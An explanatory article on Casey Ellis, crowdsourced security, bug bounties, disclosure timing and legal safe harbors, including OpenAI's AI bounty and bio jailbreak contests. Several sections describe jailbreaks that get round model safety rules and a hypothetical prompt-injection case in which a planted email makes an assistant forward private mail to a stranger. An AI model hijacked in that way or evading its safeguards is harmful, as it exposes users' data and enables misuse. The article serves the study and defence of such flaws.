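# Casey Ellis on AI bug bounties, red-teaming and vulnerability disclosure

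## Who is Casey Ellis, and how does crowdsourced security work?

Casey Ellis is an Australian security specialist and entrepreneur, best known as the founder of Bugcrowd, a company that connects organisations with outside researchers who look for weaknesses in their systems. Ellis also co-founded disclose.io, a project that standardises legal protection for those researchers, and often comments on how artificial intelligence is affecting the field. Most of Ellis's views on AI grew out of crowdsourced security, a way of testing ordinary software that Bugcrowd helped popularise in the 2010s. An organisation invites many outsiders to attack its systems on agreed terms, then tries to fix the weaknesses they find before criminals find them.

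A vulnerability is a fault in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker can use to cause harm. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities.

### From penetration tester to founder

According to the entry *Casey Ellis* in InfoconDB, an archive of security conferences, Ellis comes from Sydney and first worked as a penetration tester, someone companies hire to break into their own systems. A speaker biography at USENIX, a computing association, also lists time at Vectra Corporation and the post of chief security officer at ScriptRock. Ellis told the podcast Open Source Security in May 2026 that work on Bugcrowd began in 2011 and the company launched in 2012. Ellis acknowledges that bug bounties already existed. Bugcrowd added a platform that sits between researchers and companies and handles the awkward parts for both.

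In late 2020, Ellis spoke with Katie Moussouris, who launched Microsoft's first bug bounty in 2013 and now runs the consultancy Luta Security. In that conversation, Delinea's *Responsible Disclosure Programs with Katie Moussouris and Casey Ellis*, he said he started Bugcrowd because companies could not find enough skilled people while plenty of skilled people wanted to help, and because he wanted to keep friends out of jail. First State Super, an Australian pension fund, for example, once sent the police to the home of a researcher named Webster and threatened to sue him, before it backed down and thanked him. Fortune (2018) reported that the same fund joined a $26 million investment in Bugcrowd in March 2018. Ellis said the fund had reacted to Webster as it did because it had no clear policy for outside reports and no experience dealing with hackers.

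Ellis ran Bugcrowd until August 2017, when Ashish Gupta took over as chief executive and Ellis became chairman and chief technology officer. The company had 60,000 registered researchers, and its staff had grown from about 35 to 110 in a year. Ellis told Fortune that the board had not forced the change and that he preferred engineering and product strategy to finance and personnel. Dark Reading's *Casey Ellis* gives his later title as chief strategy officer. Stackforce's *Casey Ellis*, a copy of his career profile, dates his move to adviser and board observer to October 2024 and the end of all his operational roles to January 2026. By October 2026, the biography under Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, also listed him as principal of Tall Poppy Group and a board member at SRLDF, a legal defence fund for security researchers.

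Bugcrowd sells most of what Ellis recommends. *Casey Ellis* (Chou, 2026), a page on the company's website, lists bug bounties, disclosure programmes, penetration tests of AI systems, red-teaming and assessments of AI bias among its products. In July 2026 the company added continuous penetration testing by AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting*, 2026), so it now has products to sell whether humans or machines do the testing. Founders usually keep shares when they leave, so Ellis presumably still has a financial stake in Bugcrowd as well as a reputational one. Ellis has also worked with the leading AI laboratories on the security of their systems since late 2022. Ellis admitted to "some biases" about the value of communities like Bugcrowd's in a July 2026 interview (The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *Casey Ellis on How AI Is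 Reshaping Vulnerability Research and Patching*, 2026).

### How a programme runs

The organisation starts by writing a brief that sets out which systems outsiders may test, what methods they may use, and what rewards they can earn, with the highest reward for the most serious class of flaw. Vague wording causes trouble later. In the Delinea conversation, Ellis and Moussouris laughed about briefs that forbid researchers to take any data and then demand clear proof of the flaw. Another common rule bans "automated tools", which, taken literally, would include any computer. Ellis reads it as a ban on aggressive scanning done without thought.

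Researchers then test in their own time and write up what they find. A good report lets a stranger reproduce the problem, often by including a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. Moussouris explained that Microsoft required reliable, working code for its top rewards because it was paying partly for the checking.

The report next goes to the platform for triage, which means deciding which reports are real and which to fix first. According to Ellis (2026) in *Needle problem?*, Bugcrowd built its queues so that staff would almost never dismiss a real vulnerability, even though a plausible but false report can take up an hour of a skilled person's time. A confirmed report goes to the vendor, whose engineers fix the flaw. The researcher gets the reward only if nobody else reported the flaw first. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, a scholarly paper on the business,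 describes the platform as making its money as an intermediary between researchers and vendors.

Fixing a reported flaw can go wrong even when everyone behaves well. The first serious report that Cybrary, a training company, received through Bugcrowd concerned a login service it rented from another firm. That firm was also a Bugcrowd customer, so the report easily reached the right engineers. Cybrary's head of engineering attributed this to luck and worried about what would happen with the next such report.

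People often confuse bug bounties with three other arrangements. One is the vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel and policy for receiving reports from outsiders, with no promise of payment. Ellis likens it to a neighbourhood watch, and sees a more fundamental difference from bounties in its scope. A bounty asks a crowd to test chosen targets, so it needs a defined scope, but a disclosure programme should accept reports about anything the organisation owns, because a scope doesn't limit attackers.

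In a penetration test, the client pays a selected team for its time, whether or not the team finds anything. Bugcrowd also recruits testers for these jobs from its crowd, so penetration testing and crowdsourced security now overlap. In red-teaming, a team plays a particular adversary with a goal, such as reaching the payroll database, to see whether the defenders notice. The term is used more broadly for AI, where it means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can correct the failure.

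### Report, coordinate, publish

Ellis thinks "disclosure" is a poor word for this process because people use it both for a private message to a vendor and for an announcement to the world. Ellis splits the process into stages. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor. Then the finder, the vendor and anyone else needed for the fix coordinate on what to do. Ellis told Open Source Security that this conversation is usually the first thing to break down. The last stage is publishing an advisory, so that users know to install the fix or check whether someone has already attacked them, and so that other developers and researchers can see what the mistake looked like.

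Security researchers and vendors have long disagreed about how long a researcher should wait before publishing a vulnerability. According to Moussouris, hackers wrote the earliest policies, which gave vendors five days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, has since made 90 days, with a further 30, a common standard. Ellis cares less about the number of days than about whether the researcher warns the vendor. He thinks a researcher should tell the vendor at the outset that publication will follow on a given date, and check in halfway. Ellis told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that many skip this and publish in frustration when they get no answer, which gets the vendor's attention but also exposes users. A single deadline also doesn't suit every product. A company can often fix its own website in far less than 90 days,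 but nobody can update every implanted heart device in that time.

### Why a crowd, and why rising prices

Ellis argues for crowdsourced security on the grounds that attackers are numerous, inventive and think differently from one another. A small in-house team cannot match that variety, but a large group of outsiders might, and what they manage to do in good faith gives a fair idea of what criminals can do. Around 2015, for example, bounty hunters began searching for systems that companies had forgotten they owned, often left over from an acquisition. Security professionals had known about the problem for years, but by Ellis's account companies began to care only because of the hunters, some of whom earned millions, and new products for tracking forgotten systems followed.

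The story is plausible, though it comes from someone with a stake in it, and it also shows that a crowd goes where money is easiest to earn. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 public programmes on the rival platform HackerOne, found that with each discovery the chance of making another fell faster than the payoff rose. Researchers therefore sensibly moved on to newly launched programmes. An organisation that opens a bounty and never changes the rewards may mistake a lack of new reports for evidence that its systems are secure.

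Ellis's remedy is to treat the top reward like the temperature rating on a fireproof safe, and raise it as security improves. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for its most serious class of flaw. Many reports come in, the engineers fix the flaws, and the reports slow down. The company is like a safe that could once withstand 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and can now withstand 2,700. It raises the reward to attract people who had not thought $10,000 worth their effort, then repeats the cycle.

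In the simplest version, the reward grows steadily with time, R(t) = R₀ + εt, where R₀ is the initial reward and ε is the rate of increase. The increase is meant to make up for the growing difficulty of finding each new bug. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* points out that this gives a researcher who has found a bug a reason to delay reporting it while the reward grows. The rule that only the first reporter gets paid is a reason to report it sooner.

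The best evidence that higher rewards work comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised its rewards by up to 200% for the flaws with the greatest impact. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that Google then received more high-value reports, and that the supply of these reports responded strongly to pay. This supports Ellis's argument well, but it comes from one company with one of the largest programmes. A little-known firm that tripled its top reward might not see the same response.

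Governments and criminals also buy vulnerabilities to exploit them, and a flaw that has become hard to find is worth more to them as well. Bugcrowd's *Defensive Vulnerability Economics*, the notice for a webinar with Ellis, acknowledges that these buyers will always pay a premium, so a bounty has to rely partly on researchers who would rather sell to the defender for less.

AI has prompted a different criticism of crowdsourced security. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that anyone can now get the insight of an outside researcher from a language model. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replies in effect in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that people who all use the same models share the same blind spots. Ellis makes the same argument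 for variety, and his company, like HackerOne, sells crowdsourced security.

### Unpaid work and "bug bounty Botox"

If five people spend a week on the same flaw, only one of them gets paid, so the company gets five weeks of work and pays for a single report. *Bounty Everything* (2022), a report by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens for the research institute Data & Society, examines this kind of insecurity. (Ryan Ellis and Casey Ellis are different people.) The report describes bounty hunters as gig workers and draws on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, which announced the launch event. Hackers said that programmes welcome a diverse workforce but don't offer the job security and access that regular security staff have, according to a summary quoted in *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (2022). In *Report Launch*, a post on the forum of Casey Ellis's own project, disclose.io,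 Stevens described an industry that "relies on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems" and asked for reactions to the report.

Ellis's partial answer is rising rewards, since harder work should earn more. When hunters complain that better security has wiped out a source of income, Ellis replies that better security was the purpose all along. That is true, but it doesn't help the researcher who came second. Some advisers recommend paying grants to good researchers even when they find nothing, along with invitation-only pools and escalating prices. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that sells code audits, objected in *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) that a company which does all that has more or less hired a consulting firm. The objection is self-interested but hard to escape, because a bounty becomes more like an ordinary paid audit as it treats researchers' time more fairly.

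Moussouris has a different complaint, that some organisations use a bounty to look secure while neglecting internal security work. They invite bug reports without hiring the staff to handle them, a practice Moussouris calls "bug bounty Botox". When the US government told its agencies to set up disclosure programmes, its guidance began with deciding what was in scope. Moussouris would have begun with how many known vulnerabilities an agency could fix. Moussouris's company, Luta Security, sells this kind of preparation. The only figure Moussouris offered for it is a 37% flattening of the bug curve in ten weeks at the video-call company Zoom, a Luta client.

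Ellis largely agrees. He told Delinea that a company that spends all its time fixing individual bugs never gets to ask which framework or habit keeps producing them, and that the best bounty programmes come after long preparation. Moussouris said that few clients had left Bugcrowd for Luta.

Ellis and Moussouris did disagree about cheating. Asked whether bounties tempt insiders to plant bugs and split the reward, Ellis said he had seen no sign of it and thought the culprits would be easy to catch. Moussouris said she had seen it, and had also seen contractors on triage teams copy incoming reports and sell them to other vendors with the same flaw. Ellis answered that Bugcrowd kept most of its triage in-house, under strict rules. *CrowdStrike Links Bug Hunter to Malware Used to Find Security Flaws* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company CrowdStrike linked malware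 to a self-described bounty hunter, who allegedly used stolen access to developers' systems to find flaws to report.

Ellis does not think every organisation should run a public bounty. Bounties attract people who want money, and as early as 2014 some of them were sending Bugcrowd doctored screenshots of flaws that did not exist. He does think every organisation needs a way to hear from outsiders, because closing a programme does not stop people from looking for flaws. This is sensible advice, but Ellis admits in *Needle problem?* that the industry, Bugcrowd included, had competed on volume. Some large companies are now restricting their own programmes. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated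 reports*). Private schemes bring back a problem that Trail of Bits raised in 2019, which is that newcomers need a reputation to be invited but cannot build one without an invitation.

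## How does Ellis think flaws in AI systems should be found and reported?

Ellis sorts AI security problems by whether AI is a tool, a target or a threat. Ellis introduced the scheme in an April 2024 post and repeated it in *Dichotomies* in October 2026. AI is a tool when an attacker or defender uses it, for instance to search code for vulnerabilities. It is a target when somebody attacks the AI system itself, perhaps by tricking a company's chatbot into handing over customer records. "Threat" is the loosest label, and presumably covers harm an AI system causes without being attacked, such as giving dangerous advice to an ordinary user.

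Ellis's proposals for finding and reporting flaws mostly treat AI as a target. They start from his view that AI makes security work faster and more urgent without changing its fundamentals. If he is right, the practices of software security should carry over to AI, and companies should invite outsiders to test their systems, give them somewhere to report flaws, and pay for good reports.

Many faults in AI systems aren't vulnerabilities in the usual sense. A chatbot can give a racist answer or explain how to make a poison while its code works as the engineers intended. The term "AI flaw" covers any fault in an AI system that can cause harm, including security weaknesses and unsafe or biased output. Ellis wants one process for handling all of these flaws, but the company with the best-known AI bounty at first refused to do that.

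### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI opened a bug bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023, offering $200 for a minor finding and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one (OpenAI, 2023). According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the reward for a single flaw was normally at most $6,500. Researchers could test ChatGPT, OpenAI's API (which lets other companies' software use its models), and OpenAI's corporate accounts with outside suppliers.

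OpenAI's bug bounty programme did not pay researchers for what its models said unless the output also had a security effect that OpenAI could verify. This excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules, although researchers had already used several to make ChatGPT write malicious code. The programme's page explained that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that fixing them often took substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report these problems through a separate form, so that its own researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Ellis does not appear to have commented publicly on the exclusion, although his company hosted the page.

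OpenAI has since raised its security rewards steeply. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced an increase in the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026, the midpoints of the company's reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Before bonuses, a critical flaw in a core product can now earn $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn $100,000. Bonuses for loyalty and a well-made report can bring the top reward to $172,000. These increases are close to what Ellis recommends in his comparison to a fireproof safe, though OpenAI has not said that its old rewards had stopped attracting reports.

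Bug bounties were slower to cover safety problems, and first did so through private contests about biology. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited selected researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get a model to answer all ten of a fixed set of dangerous questions. A second contest, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first such prompt and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. By July 2026, OpenAI had made the contest permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a similar jailbreak, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post criticises OpenAI's contest for GPT-5.5 as narrow, short, open only to approved applicants and bound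 by a non-disclosure agreement. Making the contest permanent addressed the complaint about its length, but OpenAI still requires participants to be approved and to sign the agreement.

A public programme followed in March 2026. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) offered to pay for reports of some problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they don't count as vulnerabilities. Most involve agents, AI systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web or sending messages. A researcher can earn a reward for showing that text planted by an attacker reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, put the top reward at $7,500, less than a tenth of the maximum for a security flaw. Researchers submit reports through Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty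 to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, but OpenAI's own staff triage them.

Ordinary jailbreaks stayed outside the public programme. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Three years after saying that safety problems did not suit a bounty, the company now pays for those that most resemble software bugs, and for jailbreaks where the possible harm is extreme and a fixed set of questions makes success easy to judge. This brings OpenAI somewhat closer to Ellis's position, but most of its exclusions still rest on its original objection.

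Other organisers were quicker to invite the public to test AI systems for unsafe output. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, attendees took timed turns trying to make chatbots from several AI companies fail, for instance by stating falsehoods or revealing information they were instructed to keep secret. The US Defense Department opened an AI bias bounty in early 2024, with Bugcrowd among the firms running it, and paid members of the public who drew biased answers from a language model. These AI red-teaming exercises gave ordinary people a legitimate way to test for problems that OpenAI's bounty then excluded. But contests end, and someone who notices a dangerous answer afterwards still needs to know where to report it.

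### A standard report and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Ellis and 33 co-authors, addresses flaws in general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that people can put to many different uses. The group included specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. In a post for Bugcrowd explaining why he supports the paper's proposals, Ellis argued that researchers who find AI flaws often stay silent or mention them informally, so the organisations that could act never get a proper report. One reason is fear of legal trouble, which the paper proposes to address with a safe harbor for AI researchers. Another is that AI companies have no standard process for receiving reports.

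One remedy is a standard AI flaw report, which Ellis says should include details of the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw and the steps for reproducing it. These details matter more for AI than for most software because a company can change a hosted model without giving users a new version to install. A report that only names the chatbot may describe a system that no longer exists by the time anyone reads it. A common form would also let people see when reports to different companies describe the same flaw.

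Ellis also wants "flaw bounties" that pay for safety, trustworthiness and ethics problems as well as security ones. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a researcher who found a way to steal a customer's chat history could earn thousands of dollars, while one who found that the model reliably gave suicidal users dangerous advice would be directed to an unpaid form. Ellis's proposal would let both earn a reward, and it would bring more business to companies that run bounties. The same post recommends replacing email addresses with secure reporting systems that allow anonymous reports and continuing conversation, and it names Bugcrowd as a platform that could help. The proposal may still be right, but OpenAI's cautious choices are better evidence of how well bounties suit safety problems than Ellis's enthusiasm is.

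The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which Ellis called "a brilliant idea". It would send each report to everyone who needs to act on it and would manage the timetable for publication. Ellis thinks AI needs this because its supply chains are complicated and its flaws often carry over from one system to another. A trick that works on one company's model may work on a rival's, and a hospital or bank that builds a service on a model may inherit the model's flaws without knowing it.

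Ellis and his co-authors want AI systems to be tested by researchers whom the company has not chosen. A company can get some outside scrutiny by hiring researchers. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that researchers from the firm Cathedral would test its defences alongside its own staff. A hired team can see more of the system than an independent researcher can. But the company selects the team and can decide what it examines, so the team is less likely to catch a problem the company hasn't thought of.

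### One flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a researcher is testing an email assistant built on a model from an AI company called Alder. The researcher finds that reading a certain kind of message makes the assistant forward the user's private mail to a stranger. Assistants built on models from two other companies, Birch and Cedar, have the same flaw.

Under ordinary software practice, the researcher reports privately to Alder. If Alder follows a policy like *OpenAI CVE assignment policy* (OpenAI, 2025), it will aim to reply within three business days and will ask the researcher to keep the details private until it has a fix. The researcher may not think to test Birch and Cedar. If they do, they have to find each company's reporting channel and rewrite the report to fit its rules. Birch sends the report to its safety team, which has a different form, and Cedar doesn't answer.

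Alder fixes the problem in two weeks and publishes an advisory to warn its users. Some attackers read the advisory and try the same trick on Cedar's customers. If the researcher had agreed to keep everything about the flaw secret in return for a chance of payment, they might not have been free to warn Cedar.

A shared reference number would help people connect the cases. For ordinary software, that number is usually a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. But OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and false statements by models. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all followed the same policy, the flaw would probably have no shared reference number.

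Under the scheme Ellis supports, the researcher sends one report to the coordination centre. Staff there check which other models might have the flaw and alert all three AI companies, along with businesses that have built assistants on those models. Alder still needs two weeks to fix the flaw, Birch six and Cedar ten. The centre agrees with them on a publication date after the tenth week, so that Alder's advisory doesn't expose Cedar's customers. Each company could also pay a reward if its bounty covers the flaw.

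Software security already has organisations that coordinate between vendors. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for decades. Ellis openly borrows from that tradition and argues that AI companies need an equivalent that also accepts reports of safety problems.

Coordination also has drawbacks. Alder's users wait eight more weeks for a public warning, although Alder has already protected them from this attack. The centre would hold a collection of attacks that still work on widely used systems, which criminals and governments would want to steal. Cedar could also ignore the centre just as it ignored the researcher. Ellis's post doesn't explain who would pay for the centre or what it could do about a company that refused to cooperate. Still, the proposal would spare the researcher a lot of work and make it harder for Cedar to claim that nobody had told it.

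### Where the comparison with software weakens

The email example suits Ellis's argument because everybody agrees that an assistant shouldn't send private mail to strangers. But it also assumes that the attack works every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. OpenAI's safety bounty therefore requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time.

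A threshold gives the people doing triage something to check, but the result depends on how many times they try the attack, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number. If an attack works half the time and a checker runs it ten times, there is about a 38% chance that the checker will see fewer than five successes and reject a valid report.

Rare failures can also be serious. An attack that works one time in twenty falls far below OpenAI's threshold, but somebody who can try it 50 times, or send it to 50 people's assistants, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A standard flaw report would therefore need to record how many times the researcher tried the attack and how often it worked. Triage teams have met this problem before, because some ordinary software bugs are intermittent too, but with language models it is the normal case.

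Repairing flaws is a harder problem. When a programmer forgets to check a password, another programmer can add the check and test that it works. When a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a cleverly worded story, the company might train it to refuse that story or add a filter that catches it, but a different story could still work. This was OpenAI's reason for excluding safety problems in 2023, and it remains a good reason not to pay for every successful wording. Otherwise a researcher could make small changes to one jailbreak and submit each version as a new discovery.

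This contrast is too simple for ordinary security, however. In *Dichotomies*, Ellis complains that people concentrate on memory errors in code when attackers also exploit misplaced trust between systems, bad configuration and exposed secrets. He considers these problems more widespread and harder to fix at scale. A company whose staff keep leaving passwords in shared documents can't fix this with one patch either, but it would still want to hear about each one.

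The biology contests suggest that a bounty can be useful even when a complete repair is impossible, because it tests how well the safeguards work. If skilled people offered $50,000 fail to find a universal jailbreak, OpenAI has some evidence that its safeguards are hard to beat. If someone finds one, OpenAI learns about a weakness in the whole defence rather than one bad answer. A contest restricted to approved applicants gives weaker evidence, because someone who would have found a jailbreak may not have been admitted.

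People can also disagree about whether an answer is a flaw. A security team can normally settle whether something is a vulnerability by checking what the system allows each user to do. If a customer can read another customer's messages, the system has failed. There is often no such test for a political answer that one reader considers biased and another considers accurate, or for medical information that could help a nurse but harm somebody in distress. OpenAI settles the easier cases by refusing to pay for jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

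In contested cases, such as whether an answer is biased, someone has to write a standard before paying people to find violations of it. A company that writes its own can exclude whatever embarrasses it, and a coordination centre writing one for the whole industry would face pressure from every side. A standard report form can help by separating facts from judgement. The researcher and the company may never agree that an answer was biased, but they can agree on which model gave it, what the prompt was, and how often it happened. The disclosure process Ellis borrows works well for hijacked agents and leaked data. In disputes about values, it can get the complaint to the right people, but they have to settle it another way.

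### When to publish

Ellis's views on the timing of disclosure come from ordinary software. He advises researchers to give the vendor a publication date at the outset, and he thinks 90 days won't suit every product. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he said that the vendor should ideally say in advance how long it will need, given its products and customers, and then publish jointly with the researcher. If a satellite takes a year to fix, the vendor should say so. Ellis doesn't believe that vendors can prevent publication by refusing to discuss it, and he sees publication without agreement as the result of failed coordination.

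AI systems vary at least as much as other products in how quickly flaws can be fixed. A company can sometimes add a filter to its hosted chatbot within days, while retraining the model takes longer. If the company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and some users will keep running the flawed version indefinitely. A single deadline for all AI flaws would be too long for the filter and impossible to meet for the downloaded copies. Ellis's approach can work for all these cases because it requires only that both sides know the deadline and the reason for it.

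Ellis's approach fits less well when no full repair exists. Publishing a working jailbreak on the agreed day gives it to everyone, while the company may have only a partial defence to offer users. Keeping quiet leaves those users trusting a system that researchers know how to break. A researcher could instead publish which models are vulnerable, what harm the jailbreak can cause and how often it works, but leave out the prompt. A hospital could then decide whether to keep using the model, and Ellis thinks informing such decisions is much of the purpose of publication.

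OpenAI originally forbade researchers to publish anything they submitted to its bounty. Katie Moussouris told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted", that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements for pay they might never receive, and that the public should know about dangerous problems a company decides not to fix. OpenAI's 2025 policy on CVEs is more open. The company now offers to credit researchers and agree a publication timetable with them, but only once it has a fix or a sufficient defence in place, and it sets no limit on how long that may take. If nobody can fully repair a flaw, the researcher could wait forever, unless they set a publication date at the start, as Ellis advises.

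The biology contests are the strongest case for keeping a prompt secret indefinitely, since a universal jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and letting them post their winning prompts would be reckless. But the company could publish how many people tried, how many succeeded and whether it has since blocked the method, without helping anyone repeat it.

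## What legal protection does Ellis want for people who test software and AI?

Ellis wants the law and company policies to treat good-faith research as lawful from the start. He means testing intended to find and fix flaws while avoiding harm. Ellis told Open Source Security that early computer-crime laws treat anyone who hacks a computer as "automatically a bad person" who has to prove otherwise. He thinks this scares off people whose work would make the internet safer. His main remedy is the safe harbor, a commitment not to punish or sue researchers who follow stated rules.

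Ellis is right about the practical effect of the law in the United States. The main hacking offence doesn't require a bad motive, so a researcher who meant well may have no defence. But his complaint is wrong if taken literally, because a prosecutor still has to prove every part of an offence.

### How two US laws catch researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy notices that the web address of a receipt ends in a number, changes one digit to see what happens, and sees a stranger's prescription. The customer has found a serious vulnerability but may also have broken the law. If the customer reports it by email, the pharmacy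 might thank them or call the police, depending largely on who reads the message.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which include software. A researcher who buys a voting machine and breaks the encryption on its code can violate this rule without pirating anything. The government grants exemptions for three years at a time. In October 2024 it renewed the exemption for good-faith security research, and nobody opposed the renewal, according to the Federal Register (2024). Petitions for the next period were due on 24 August 2026, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), the weekly bulletin of Ellis's project disclose.io, warned that the exemption would lapse without a petition.

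### What disclose.io provides

disclose.io tries to reduce these risks without waiting for legislators. Ellis dates it to "2018 or so", and Bugcrowd launched it under that name in August 2018. Biographies that give 2014 or 2016 may be counting earlier work. In Delinea's *Crowdsourced Security & Vulnerability Disclosure with Casey Ellis*, he said that an early template came from Bugcrowd and the law firm CipherLaw, before he joined forces with Amit Elazari, who was studying the law of bug bounties at UC Berkeley.

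The core of the project is a free model policy. Ellis said lawyers had never had to invite in people they thought of as probable criminals, so they tried to cover every possible case and wrote very long policies. Many of the researchers who had to follow these policies were not lawyers and spoke English as a second language.

A company that adopts the model policy declares that research within its rules is authorised under anti-hacking law. It promises not to sue over accidental violations made in good faith, or over bypassed technical locks, and it waives any of its own terms of service that would forbid the testing. In return, researchers must stay within the systems the policy covers, stop as soon as they encounter anyone's personal data, and give the company reasonable time to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the pharmacy had adopted this policy, it would protect a customer who saw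 one prescription and reported it, but probably not one who downloaded ten thousand to make the point more forcefully. Ellis wants the safe harbor to work for companies as well as researchers, so a company can still take legal action against a criminal.

disclose.io also keeps a directory of disclosure programmes and ranks organisations from level 0, where a researcher can find nobody to contact, to level 5. A level 3 organisation promises not to take legal action. At level 4 it explicitly authorises the testing, and at level 5 it also commits to a public timetable for publishing flaws. The step from 3 to 4 matters more than it seems. A promise not to sue leaves the possible offence in place. Under the CFAA, though, the offence depends on a lack of authorisation, so an owner who grants permission makes it much harder for anyone, including a prosecutor, to show that a crime took place.

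Ellis hopes that customers will come to trust organisations that are open about their flaws. But the ranking measures only what an organisation has published, so a company with a well-worded policy can rank well and still ignore the reports it receives. The project also helps Bugcrowd commercially. Ellis told Delinea that it "clears the snow off the road" for Bugcrowd's sales.

The project also keeps a public archive of legal threats. Researchers can upload evidence that a vendor has used the CFAA, the DMCA or another law to suppress good-faith work, and disclose.io publishes it. Ellis says such threats are no longer the norm but still happen. The archive can prove that they happen but can't show how common they are, because researchers who gave in quietly may never submit anything. *Running With Scissors*, the project's blog, describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas as the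 first qualitative research on how researchers experience legal risk.

The US government took the same approach in September 2020, when CISA (2020), the agency that oversees civilian federal cybersecurity, ordered agencies to set up disclosure programmes. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* strongly recommends that agencies keep its wording on authorisation. Ellis says CISA's directive drew on disclose.io's language, and that election security programmes later used the same language. The claim that CISA borrowed directly comes only from Ellis and his project, but CISA plainly shares their view that authorisation is the part to get right.

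### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge. If the specialists advise against a charge, prosecutors must at least inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead.

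Ellis gives the department most of the credit but says disclose.io helped push it to act. He says tens of thousands of people were using the model policy, and lawyers at Amazon's cloud business had contributed to it, so officials could see that the idea worked. His account is plausible, but disclose.io's influence is hard to separate from that of years of other lobbying.

Ellis also overstates the change. He told Delinea that prosecutors now had to assume good intent and prove a crime, and spoke of the department "amending" the CFAA. Only Congress can amend the Act. The department changed its instructions about which cases to bring, and it could change them again, just as the 2022 policy replaced one from 2014 with immediate effect. Court rulings are more durable. Ellis (2026) says in *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board* that he joined a brief in *Van Buren v. United States*,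 the 2021 Supreme Court case that narrowed the CFAA.

The charging policy also has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out, so a vendor can still sue. It doesn't bind the states either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that some state laws are even broader than the federal one. Ellis's example is Missouri, where politicians turned on a journalist who had found a problem by pressing F12, the key that shows a web page's source code. Ellis hopes that if enough companies and states adopt similar protections, the rest will follow.

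### Why tests for bias fall outside

The Justice Department's definition covers only research into security flaws, which leaves out other AI flaws such as bias. It wouldn't cover a researcher who sends a recruitment chatbot thousands of job applications, identical except for the applicant's name, to see whether it favours some ethnic groups. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

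Prison is still unlikely. Under the same policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. The company is more likely to close the researcher's account, which can end a study without any court case. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers also worry about hurting their chances of a job at the companies they criticise.

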